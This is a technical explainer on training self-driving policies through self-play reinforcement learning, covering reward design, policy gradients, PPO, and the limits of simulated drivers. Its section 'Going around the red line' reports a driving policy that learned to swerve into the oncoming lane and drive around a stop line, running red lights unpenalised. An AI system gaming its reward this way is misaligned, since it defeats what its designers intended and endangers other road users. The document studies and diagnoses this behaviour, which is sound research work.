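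The agents are all copies of one network, so the simulator varies them to keep them from behaving alike. Each agent draws a random length between 0.8 and 7 metres and a width between 0.8 and 3, which covers everything from a pedestrian to a truck. It also draws limits on its speed and acceleration and, as in Tartu, the weights in its own reward function. The penalty for a collision, for example, is a random weight between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the agent's speed in metres per second, so an agent that hits something at 10 m/s loses between 1 and 4 points. Other weights govern red lights, comfort, reversing and staying in lane. Some of the resulting drivers are cautious, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

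An agent receives its own settings but not those of other agents, so it has to drive in a way that works whatever their settings are. The simulator also makes up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake hard for no reason. The developers leave these agents' experience out of the training data so that the network learns to cope with erratic drivers but doesn't learn to drive erratically. The jaywalkers and crashed vehicles in TerraZero serve a similar purpose.

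A diagnostic test shows how much the copies change during training. An obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million agent steps, the vehicles drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got past. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably.

### Seventeen and a half years without an incident

Gigaflow's best-known result is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents in its own simulated world. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not break incidents down by type or severity, so the average counts a scraped kerb the same as a head-on crash.

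The two figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, including waiting. Each simulated world held 50 vehicles and ran for ten minutes. The vehicles were between 1.5 and 2.5 metres wide, so the simulation included nothing the size of a pedestrian or bicycle. The safety-first settings included the maximum penalties for collisions and red lights. The developers also removed the noise in vehicle motion, replaced the random traffic lights with ordinary ones, and made other vehicles look 10 centimetres larger on each side than they were. The agents made 15 decisions a second, up from about three in training. These choices are reasonable for building a stable traffic simulator, which is how the paper presents the result.

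At such low rates, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found during development that very rare simulator bugs caused most of the remaining collisions and road departures. Most of the remaining departures involved thin gaps in the map's road surface, some under a millimetre wide. The group repeatedly watched videos of incidents, fixed the problems that weren't the driver's fault, and trained again.

Let C(π, μ) be the crash probability when the ego vehicle uses policy π and the other drivers behave according to the distribution μ. The self-play test measures C(π, π), whereas the crash probability among human drivers is C(π, h), where h is the distribution of their behaviour. The two can differ even with perfect software. Training in self-play lowers C(π, π) by changing the policy of the ego vehicle and the other vehicles together, so some of the reduction may come from the other vehicles.

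In the left-turn example from the previous section, suppose self-play produces drivers who always yield to a turning car. A policy that turns into every gap of 2 seconds or more then never crashes among its copies and never wastes time waiting, so training does not make it more careful. The human drivers in the example yield only 30% of the time, and among them the same policy crashes in 12% of episodes.

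Copies of a policy can also settle on a convention that people don't share. Cars can avoid colliding if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right, so two populations trained separately could each have a perfect record and still crash when they met. The reward in Gigaflow rules out this case by penalising travel against the lane direction, but it can't cover every convention about who goes first at a narrow gap or how closely to pass.

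In their 2026 human-data paper, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured the difference using a policy trained by plain self-play, without human driving data. It collided in 1.0% of unseen scenarios when the other vehicles were driven by copies of itself, and in 2.7% when they replayed recorded human driving. Part of the increase occurs because replayed drivers can't react. But the policy was at fault in 2.1% of the scenarios with replayed drivers, about twice its total collision rate among copies.

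### Pulling self-play towards human driving

Several groups have tried to keep the speed of self-play while making the copies of the policy drive more like people. They penalise the copies for behaving differently from a model of human driving, which they call the reference or the anchor.

Chang and colleagues use CAT-K as the reference in SPACeR. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward for reaching goals and avoiding crashes, plus a bonus that is larger the more probable its action is under the reference model. The training objective also subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

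D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | o) log [π(a | o) / π_ref(a | s)],

a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and becomes large if the policy favours actions that the reference considers almost impossible. The reference sees the whole scene s, while the policy sees only its own surroundings o. To make the two comparable, both choose from the same 200 short movements, five times a second. The large model has to run only during training, and the trained network, with about 65,000 parameters, drives without it.

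On the Sim Agents benchmark, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and CAT-K 0.766. The average distance between simulated and recorded positions, in the best of several runs, was 12.7 metres for plain self-play, 4.1 for SPACeR and 1.5 for CAT-K. SPACeR recovers a good part of the realism at roughly ten times the simulation speed. But in the main experiment only the vehicles learned, while pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded tracks. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reference model and how much from the recorded human tracks.

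Their own experiment removes that ambiguity. The policy controls all road users during training, and human driving influences it only through the anchor, a small network trained to imitate the recorded driver of the data-collection car. They varied the anchor's training data from 10 minutes to 30 hours. The reward is deliberately simple, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

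They also reverse the KL divergence, using D(anchor ‖ π) where SPACeR uses D(π ‖ π_ref). This form is large when the policy gives almost no probability to behaviour the human anchor produces, so it mainly discourages the policy from losing that behaviour.

The table gives the results on 10,000 unseen scenarios. The last four columns come from tests among replayed humans. A trip is clean if the vehicle reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

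| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Road departures | Clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play + 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play + 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play + 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play + 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
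| SMART with closed-loop tuning, 52 days | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but it also more than doubled road departures, and the share of clean trips hardly changed. The stronger argument for the anchor is its effect on how the policy drives. Agents took 64 steps on average to reach their goals, up from 38, and they kept larger gaps and yielded more. The share of collisions that changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with half an hour of data and did not improve with more.

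The benefit was smaller in difficult traffic. On the 200 scenarios with the most crossing paths, half an hour of human data cut the at-fault collision rate from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed humans and from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM drivers. With three hours of data, the rate among IDM drivers was 3.6%, almost the same as with none. The variety of starting scenes mattered far more. In the same scenarios with replayed traffic, plain self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 46.2% after training on only ten scenes, compared with 4.9% after training on 50,000.

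All these tests use stand-ins for people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues say it is still unclear how well results from tests with replayed and rule-based drivers carry over to real roads.

The simulator in Xiaomi's DriveZero can assign each background agent a different source of behaviour. In the standard training setup, only the ego vehicle learns, while other vehicles mostly follow IDM, a few may brake suddenly in front of it, and pedestrians repeat their logged movements. In an alternative setup, the policy also drives some of the other vehicles. *DriveZero* reports that this brought only a small benefit on nuPlan over training a single car.

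The Xiaomi team attributes the result to the benchmark. nuPlan's own traffic runs on IDM, so a policy trained with IDM drivers has practised with the same kind of drivers it meets in the test, and skill in subtler interactions doesn't raise its score. The team uses the self-play version for real-world deployment because they expect real drivers to respond more like the copies than like IDM. Their explanation is plausible, but nuPlan can't confirm it because its drivers don't negotiate, so it can't test whether a policy has learned to.

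### Drivers who respond strategically

A more basic objection to the whole approach is that people don't act at random. They have intentions that nobody else can see, and they choose their actions partly by predicting what the other car will do. If the ego vehicle's policy changes, their behaviour changes with it, so a distribution measured under the old policy no longer describes them accurately.

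A small game shows how this could happen. Two cars reach a narrow gap from opposite sides. If both go, they crash and each loses 100. If only one goes, it gains 1 and the car that waits gets 0. If both wait, each loses 1. Suppose other drivers go with probability q. The ego vehicle's expected payoff is (1 − q) − 100q if it goes and −(1 − q) if it waits, so going is better when q is below 1/51, or about 2%.

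Suppose recordings put q at 1%. A policy trained against that distribution always goes, and the simulator predicts a crash in 1% of encounters. But once drivers learn that these cars never wait, their best response is always to wait, and the crashes stop. If the recordings had put q at 3%, the policy would always wait. Drivers who noticed would always go first, and the simulator, in which other drivers wait 97% of the time, would be wrong about nearly every encounter. In both cases the recorded frequency was accurate when it was measured. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that statistical regularities can break down when a government changes its policy in reliance on them.

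Part of the objection concerns hidden intentions, and probability theory has a standard way to handle those. The simulator gives each driver a hidden type z, such as "in a hurry" or "will yield", draws it at the start, and lets the driver's actions depend on it. An observer who can't see the type averages over the possibilities, weighted by what the driver has done so far:

P(bₜ | hₜ) = Σ_z P(z | hₜ) P(bₜ | hₜ, z).

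The first factor inside the sum changes as evidence comes in. In the left-turn example, 30% of drivers yield, 69% hold their speed and 1% accelerate. Suppose the ego vehicle watches the oncoming car briefly before measuring the gap. During that time, 80% of the drivers who will yield slow down, as do 5% of those who will hold their speed (they briefly lift off the accelerator) and none of those who will accelerate. If the car slows, the probability that its driver will yield rises from 30% to 87%, and the probability that the driver will accelerate falls from 1% to zero.

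Gaps between 3 and 5 seconds are dangerous only if the oncoming car accelerates. A policy that accepts those gaps when it sees that the car has slowed, and otherwise waits for a gap of at least 5 seconds, turns in 59% of episodes and never crashes. Without that observation, the best crash-free policy turns in 50%.

Gigaflow's random reward weights are hidden types of this sort. Its network has no memory and reacts to current positions and speeds, so it can learn to be careful around unknown drivers but can't build up evidence about a particular driver over several seconds. The policies in the 2026 human-data experiments have a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next, which makes this inference possible.

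Dependence on history also answers part of the strategic objection, because hₜ includes the ego vehicle's moves. If the ego vehicle creeps forward and the other driver responds by stopping, a good enough model of P(bₜ | hₜ) includes that response, whatever the driver's reasoning. SMART and similar models condition on the past in this way. The trajectory formula then holds for any fixed policy and any settled population of drivers, even if those drivers act strategically.

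This leaves out reputation. A driver who has met a hundred of these cars has expectations that aren't in the history of the present encounter. A large fleet of cautious cars might change a city's driving habits, though a single test car hardly will. The distribution then depends on the policy, and a developer who keeps P fixed while improving π is optimising against driver behaviour that may have changed. Measuring P again after each major change would help, but this can only be done once the new policy is on the road.

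Game theory treats road users' behaviour as interdependent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their simulated traffic as a partially observed stochastic game, in which agents act simultaneously, each with its own goals and a view of only part of the scene. The natural solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. Self-play is a rough way of searching for an equilibrium, since every agent keeps adjusting to the current behaviour of the others.

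A game can have several equilibria. When two cars meet at the narrow gap, the convention could be that the northbound car goes first or that the southbound car does, and either is safe if everyone follows it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues cite the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games, where self-play agents developed conventions that worked among themselves but failed with human partners. On this view, the policy learns from half an hour of human driving which equilibrium people already use.

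A game-theoretic model must also specify what the players want. Gigaflow draws its collision weights uniformly between 0 and 3 to produce varied traffic, and that range isn't based on measurements of how much human drivers care about collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights until the policy matches a recorded driver. Doing that for a large sample of drivers would replace the uniform range with an estimated distribution of types, which could then be checked against held-out recordings.

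## The expected return and how a policy is trained on it

Once a simulator can sample whole drives, including the behaviour of other road users, a developer can score each one and adjust the policy until the average score stops rising. The way a program computes that score determines much of what the trained car does, including some things nobody intended.

### The objective

Write θ for the weights of the policy network and R(τ) for the return of a trajectory τ, which is the total reward of that episode. The expected return is

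J(θ) = E[R(τ)] = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ),

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Training is a search for the weights that make J(θ) as large as possible. The weights matter only through P_θ(τ), because they set the probabilities of the policy's actions. Changing θ doesn't change what a given drive is worth, only how often drives like it occur.

R can be any function of the trajectory. In practice, a program computes a reward for each step and adds up the rewards, usually after multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Gigaflow uses γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so a reward one minute ahead is multiplied by about 0.82.

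Discounting favours policies that hurry. If the rest of a drive is worth 4 points, waiting 10 seconds at a red light loses 0.13 points and waiting a minute loses 0.73. An agent that loses 0.5 points for running the light therefore does better to wait if the light lasts 10 seconds, but to drive through if it lasts a minute. For this reason, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. They report that the trained agents also wait at the much longer lights in benchmarks, and they attribute this to the network reacting only to the present scene.

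### The price of a crash

The left-turn example shows what maximising an average can do. The ego vehicle turns across an oncoming car if the gap is at least g seconds and otherwise waits. At gaps between 3 and 5 seconds, only the 1% of drivers who accelerate cause a crash. Let a completed turn earn 1, waiting earn 0 and a crash cost r. For g between 3 and 5, the expected return is

J(g) = [(8 − g) − 0.01(1 + r)(5 − g)] / 6.

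Raising g by one second gives up a sixth of all turns, which lowers the expected return by 1/6. It also avoids some crashes, each of which would have lost the point for the turn and a further r, so the expected return rises by 0.01(1 + r)/6. These effects cancel at r = 99.

| Crash penalty r | Expected return at g = 3 | At g = 4 | At g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.663 | 0.582 | 0.500 |
| 99 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
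| 200 | 0.163 | 0.332 | 0.500 |

When the crash penalty is below 99, the best threshold is 3 seconds, and the car crashes in one episode in 300. (If r is below about 0.43, the best threshold is 2 seconds.) When the penalty is above 99, the best threshold is 5 seconds, and the car never crashes. Raising the penalty from 10 to 90 therefore doesn't change the best policy, but raising it from 98 to 100 moves the best threshold from 3 seconds to 5.

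No threshold between 3 and 5 seconds is ever the unique best, because accepting any gap in that range carries the same 99% chance of gaining 1 point and 1% chance of losing r. Either all of these gaps are worth accepting or none is. J(g) is a straight line in g, so its maximum is at one end of the range unless the line is flat.

The jump comes from the crude model of the other driver. If the crash risk instead fell steadily from 2% at a gap of 3 seconds to zero at 5, the best threshold would move gradually, to 4 seconds at r = 99 and 4.5 at r = 199. It would never reach 5, so some crashes would remain at any finite penalty. In both versions, the penalty sets how many completed turns offset one crash, and the best policy turns whenever the probability of a crash is below 1/(1 + r).

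Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a reckless overtaking policy can have a higher expected return than a careful one. If a crash has probability p and penalty r, it lowers the expected return by pr, which may be less than the value of the extra successful manoeuvres. Making r very large can offset that gain, but rare, huge penalties make the expected return hard to estimate.

Published driving rewards use much smaller penalties than 99. In Gigaflow, the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is at most 4 points and a waypoint adds 1, so under the rule above the policy would accept a 20% risk of crashing. But waiting at a real junction usually only delays the next waypoint. If a 10-second wait lowers its value from 1 to 0.967, going at once is better only when the risk is below about 0.7%. A crash that ends the drive also forfeits every later waypoint, which lowers the acceptable risk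 further. The policy's caution therefore depends as much on the value lost by waiting as on the crash penalty.

### The gradient of an average

When a policy has a single threshold, a small table is enough to find the best value. Training a network with 600,000 weights requires the gradient ∇J(θ), the list of numbers that gives how fast J changes with each weight. Computing it by differentiating the simulator is impractical because nobody has a formula for how other drivers respond, and the return jumps when two vehicles touch.

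The likelihood-ratio method avoids both problems. Since θ appears only in the probabilities,

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ) ∇P_θ(τ).

Multiplying and dividing each term by P_θ(τ) turns this back into an average over trajectories, which a simulator can sample:

∇J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ) [∇P_θ(τ) / P_θ(τ)] = Σ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ).

The last step uses the rule that the derivative of log x is 1/x times the derivative of x. The probability of a trajectory is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

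log P_θ(τ) = Σₜ log P(sₜ | everything before t) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum covers the starting situation, the physics and the other road users. None of it contains θ, so its gradient is zero, and what remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Theorem 1 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives a way to estimate the gradient of the expected return. A program runs some episodes, computes how each weight affects the log-probability of the actions the policy took, and multiplies by the return. Following this gradient makes actions from high-scoring drives more likely. The program needs samples of other drivers' behaviour but no formula for it.

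The derivation doesn't use the Markov assumption, so each state can depend on the entire history. It does assume that the policy chooses its action from sₜ alone, but the developer controls that and can give the network a memory. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the result "more an observation than a novel derivation", since the formula was already well known. They support the theorem with a proof and present their driving experiment as a demonstration. The experiment used proprietary software to simulate a merge in which cars from both sides may need to cross over.

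In a simple example of the estimator, the gap is 4 seconds, the crash penalty is 50, and the policy turns with probability ½, which a single weight θ sets through the logistic function. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is then +½ for turning and −½ for waiting.

- A safe turn has probability 0.495 and contributes 1 × ½ = 0.5.
- A crash has probability 0.005 and contributes −50 × ½ = −25.
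- Waiting has probability 0.5 and contributes 0.

The average is 0.2475 − 0.125 = 0.1225, which is positive, so training makes turning more likely, as it should for r below 99. But 199 of every 200 episodes contain no crash, and the estimated benefit of turning is much too high in a batch without crashes.

The theorem holds only if the other drivers' behaviour does not depend on θ, which is not true in self-play. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the simulated drivers into two groups. One group learned while the other kept its policy fixed, and they swapped roles whenever training converged, for ten rounds. In Gigaflow, all agents learn at once, each from its own return. Each agent's gradient is correct if the others stay as they are, but the same update changes them too. This kind of self-play therefore does not ascend a single fixed J(θ), and Theorem 1 does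 not guarantee that it converges.

### Baselines and advantages

The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the car earns 10 points before it reaches the junction, whatever it does there. Apart from the crashes, every return is 10 or 11, so the update strongly raises the probability of whichever action the policy tried, turning or waiting. The policy improves only because the update raises the better action's probability slightly more, and it takes many samples for that difference to show.

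The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the return. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the current action or anything after it. The reason is that the action probabilities always add up to 1, so

Σₐ π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0,

and multiplying by a constant b still gives zero.

A natural baseline is the value V(s), the average return from state s onwards under the current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action. In the junction calculation, turning is worth 0.49 and waiting 0, so V is 0.245 and the advantages are +0.245 and −0.245, unaffected by the 10 points from earlier in the drive.

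Nobody knows V exactly, so training usually includes a second network, the critic, that learns to predict it. The prediction error at one step is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. It is positive when the step turned out better than the critic expected. The usual advantage estimate adds up these errors with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

With Gigaflow's settings, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13 steps, or four seconds. A smaller λ reduces the noise in the estimate but makes it depend more on the critic.

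This reliance partly brings back the Markov assumption. A critic that receives only the present scene can't distinguish a driver who has just hesitated from one who has not, so its prediction for the next state may be wrong for both, and any error enters the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define versions of Q and V that depend on the whole history, which keeps the mathematics exact. They found these harder to estimate and used a simpler baseline in their experiment.

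### Limiting each update

The gradient is valid only for the policy that produced the data. After a large change to the weights, the old episodes no longer represent what the car would do. Collecting new episodes after every small update is wasteful, but making many updates on the same episodes can badly degrade the policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a compromise. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the new and old probabilities of each sampled action,

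ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

and maximise the average of

min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ),

where clip holds ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy braked with probability 10% in some state, and braking had a positive advantage. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 12%. If braking had a negative advantage, lowering the probability would improve the objective only down to 8%. If an update wrongly lowers the probability of an action with positive advantage to 5%, taking the minimum keeps the full gradient, which raises the probability again. Clipping does not impose a hard limit, since gradients from other samples can still push a probability past 12%.

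Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. The tasks were small and involved no driving, but PPO has since become the usual choice for self-play driving.

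### One training iteration

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a PPO iteration as data collection followed by an inner optimisation loop. In Gigaflow, a PPO iteration proceeds as follows.

1. The simulator runs its 38,400 parallel worlds for 128 steps, or 38 seconds of driving. All the agents sample their actions from the current network. With about 2.6 million agents at a time, this produces roughly 330 million agent steps.
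2. The critic estimates the value of each state, and a program computes the advantages. Where a time limit cut an episode short, the program adds the critic's estimate of later rewards, as in Tartu.
3. The program discards every step whose advantage is close to zero, meaning below 1% of a running average of the largest. This filter makes training 2.3 times as fast.
4. The program divides the remaining steps into batches of 256,000. For each batch, it computes the gradient of the clipped objective, plus a small bonus for keeping the choice of action random, and changes the policy's weights. It also moves the critic's predictions closer to the returns. It goes through the data three times.
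5. The program throws the data away, and the updated network drives in the next iteration.

A full run of a trillion agent steps takes about 3,000 such iterations. Training only makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed, without ever specifying what the network should have done at a junction. What the network learns therefore depends on the reward function.

### What goes into a driving reward

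A minimal reward function rewards reaching a goal and penalises collisions and leaving the road. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one of their policies this way and report that it needed almost no tuning. However, the policy ignored comfort and lane position and had adapted to its training partners. On their 1,000 most interactive scenarios, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 among rule-based drivers and 38.8 among replayed human drivers.

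Larger projects add terms for red lights, comfort and lane-keeping. The table lists the Tartu project's rewards with each weight at its maximum. The last column divides each reward by the 0.25 points given for a waypoint.

| Event | Reward at maximum weight | In waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | +1 |
| Hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s | −2 | −8 |
| Hitting the road edge at 10 m/s | −2 | −8 |
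| Crossing a red stop line | −1 | −4 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −0.1 per second | −0.4 per second |
| Driving against the lane direction | −0.25 per second | −1 per second |
| Driving 1 metre off the preferred line | −0.024 per second | −0.1 per second |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | +0.0025 per second | +0.01 per second |

A route has at most eight waypoints, so the penalty for one collision at 10 m/s cancels the waypoint rewards of a whole route. Four seconds in the wrong direction incur the same penalty as running a red light. Sisask and colleagues largely followed Gigaflow, which has similar terms on a different scale. They didn't derive these ratios from accident costs or traffic law.

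Some reward terms exist mainly to help training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that a small reward for moving forward sped up early learning and produced agents better at avoiding gridlock. They also apply a tiny penalty at every step, except while the car stands still, so that waiting at a junction isn't penalised twice.

### Giving each agent its own weights

If c is an agent's list of randomly drawn reward weights, its return in either project is

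R_c(τ) = c₁F₁(τ) + c₂F₂(τ) + …,

where F₁ might count collisions (as a negative number) and F₂ red-light violations. The network receives c as an input, so it represents a family of policies π_θ(a | s, c), and training maximises the average over c as well as over episodes.

A developer can then change how the trained network drives by changing c. Distelzweig and colleagues drew ten weights for each agent during training, and later fixed the weights at three settings to get aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from one network without further training. The variety is limited because every agent shares one network. *SHRED* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for this and gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards, physics and goals.

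Sisask and colleagues checked whether the weights in the policy's input actually changed its behaviour. In the last tenth of their Transformer's training, 49% of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1. About 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a vehicle, so pairs with one were roughly four times as likely to collide as pairs without. If one driver had a low weight, the other driver's weight made little difference. Agents with very low road-edge weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 brought no further improvement, presumably because there is little to gain from hitting a kerb.

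Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 200 random settings through nuPlan scenarios and measured which weights best explained the differences between the resulting paths. Preferred lane position explained the most, followed by how close the car had to get to a waypoint. The collision weight was not in the top six, which makes sense in mostly uneventful traffic, where cautious and reckless drivers follow much the same path.

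Sisask and colleagues use the maximum weights for evaluation, but these are rare in training. The collision, road-edge and red-light weights are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so only one agent in a thousand has all three above 0.9. The agent they would deploy therefore relies heavily on what the network learned from less careful agents.

### The Tartu policies on CARLA

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks with PPO on a map with 436 km of drivable lanes, each for eight to ten days on a single GPU. The Deep Sets network, which summarises the surrounding objects by taking maximum values, trained on 630 years of driving. The Transformer, which relates every object to every other, is slower and trained on 57 years. Gigaflow used 9,500 years of driving and a network ten times as large.

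They then tested both on three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's driving score starts from the percentage of the route completed and falls with each infraction. Route completion is in brackets.

| Routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

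The policies lost many more points by taking wrong turns, getting stuck, and breaking CARLA's rules on red lights and stop signs than by crashing, so crashes don't explain most of the gap. The Transformer hit or was hit by 15 vehicles and one pedestrian across all the tests, which Sisask and colleagues describe as broadly similar to Gigaflow. Gigaflow also had an advantage on these routes because it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps.

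The stuck cars show how much the policies relied on other drivers cooperating. In one typical case, the policy's car pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car. Both braked, and then neither moved, because CARLA's scripted drivers don't back off or squeeze past.

### Going around the red line

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator penalises a car that touches the line while the light is red, but CARLA penalises a car that isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes, even if it crossed the line legally. These violations come from the difference between the two rules, and the policy had no way to learn CARLA's.

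The other 16%, about 18 cases, are reward hacking, which means earning reward or avoiding a penalty in a way the designer did not intend. The simulated stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line, and ran the red light without a penalty.

The reward table shows why this can increase the return. Crossing the red line subtracts 1 point. Driving against the lane direction subtracts at most 0.25 points per second, so a two-second detour loses at most 0.5. The loss is often much smaller during training, because half of the agents have a lane-direction weight that is at most a tenth of the maximum. The detour also has to score higher than waiting for green, which depends on how much the delay lowers the return. The gradient formula contains only the return, so if the detour does score higher, training makes it more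 likely, however dangerous or illegal it is on a real road.

It is unclear why Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights in the same tests. Its red-light penalty is also at most 1, and its penalty for driving against traffic for one second at 10 m/s is at most 0.275 points, nearly the same as in Tartu. Sisask and colleagues note that the two projects model traffic lights in much the same way, but they do not explain the difference in results. Gigaflow's longer training or its experience of CARLA's maps may have helped, but neither group tested this.

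Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction on red, wherever the car entered it. The penalty would remove this particular loophole, but they found the loophole only by watching recordings. The average return did not reveal it, because a successful detour looks like an ordinary high-scoring drive.

### Stopping only for traffic

Stop-sign violations were also common. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of them. In 62%, the junction was empty or the car did not need to give way. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

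The reward has no term for stop signs. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are far more common there, so the developers left out a penalty for driving past an empty junction. By Tartu's standard, most of the 62% are correct driving, though CARLA counts them as violations. It is unclear whether Gigaflow penalises stop-sign violations, because the paper's main text lists stop signs among the penalties but its appendix mentions only red lights.

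A further test suggests where the dangerous 14% come from. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which one car arrived on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome in only one encounter.

The policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has priority. The return is the same whichever car waits when all the cars run copies of the policy. But a human driver on the main road expects the other car to stop and may not brake in time if it doesn't.

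The car was similarly inconsistent with pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Only stopping resembles what a driving instructor would ask for, but all of these outcomes avoid the collision penalty.

The policy learned to follow some rules without a specific reward for doing so. In 127 of 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes first, although for left turns it did so only one to three seconds before turning.

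### Faults of the reward and of the test

To tell a faulty reward from a faulty test, a developer has to watch the drives and decide what the car should have done. If bad driving earned a high return, as in the detours around red lines, the reward needs changing. If the driving was acceptable but scored poorly on the benchmark, changing the reward to match the benchmark may raise the score without improving the driving.

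Benchmarks can't answer the question because they score driving differently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan has no penalty for running red lights and strongly rewards progress. They attribute 16% of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA to unclear checks for stop signs and red lights.

Other failures are bad driving. In Waymax, the Tartu Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures there, from both networks, and in about a third of them the car hit the road edge. The reward already penalises that as heavily as a collision, so a longer training run or a larger network is a more plausible remedy than another reward term.

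Adding reward terms also gets harder as the rules get subtler. A program can easily detect that a car has touched a line, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for it to decide whether a car yielded. In their 2026 human-data paper, Cornelisse and colleagues call extensive reward engineering brittle and labour-intensive, and they take driving conventions from recorded driving instead. Sisask and colleagues suggest doing the same for yielding.

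## Crash probability as a training objective

Crash probability is a poor training objective on its own, because a good driver crashes so rarely that training episodes contain few crashes to learn from, and a car can avoid all of them by staying parked. The same problems arise when the crash penalty is so large that nothing can outweigh it. Both approaches are attempts to avoid the loopholes that a reward with many terms can leave, like the detours around red lines.

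Write I(τ) for the collision indicator, so that the crash probability of a policy with weights θ is p(θ) = E[I(τ)]. If an episode with a crash returns −r and any other episode returns U(τ), the expected return is

J(θ) = E[(1 − I(τ)) U(τ)] − p(θ) r.

Crashes therefore enter the usual training objective as the term −pr. The indicator has the same value for a scratched bumper and a fatal crash, which is a separate problem.

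### Minimising, penalising and bounding

A developer can minimise the crash probability p(θ) and ignore everything else. Another option is to penalise crashes and maximise J(θ), in which case enough completed manoeuvres can outweigh a crash. A third is to set a limit on p(θ) and look for the most useful policy within it.

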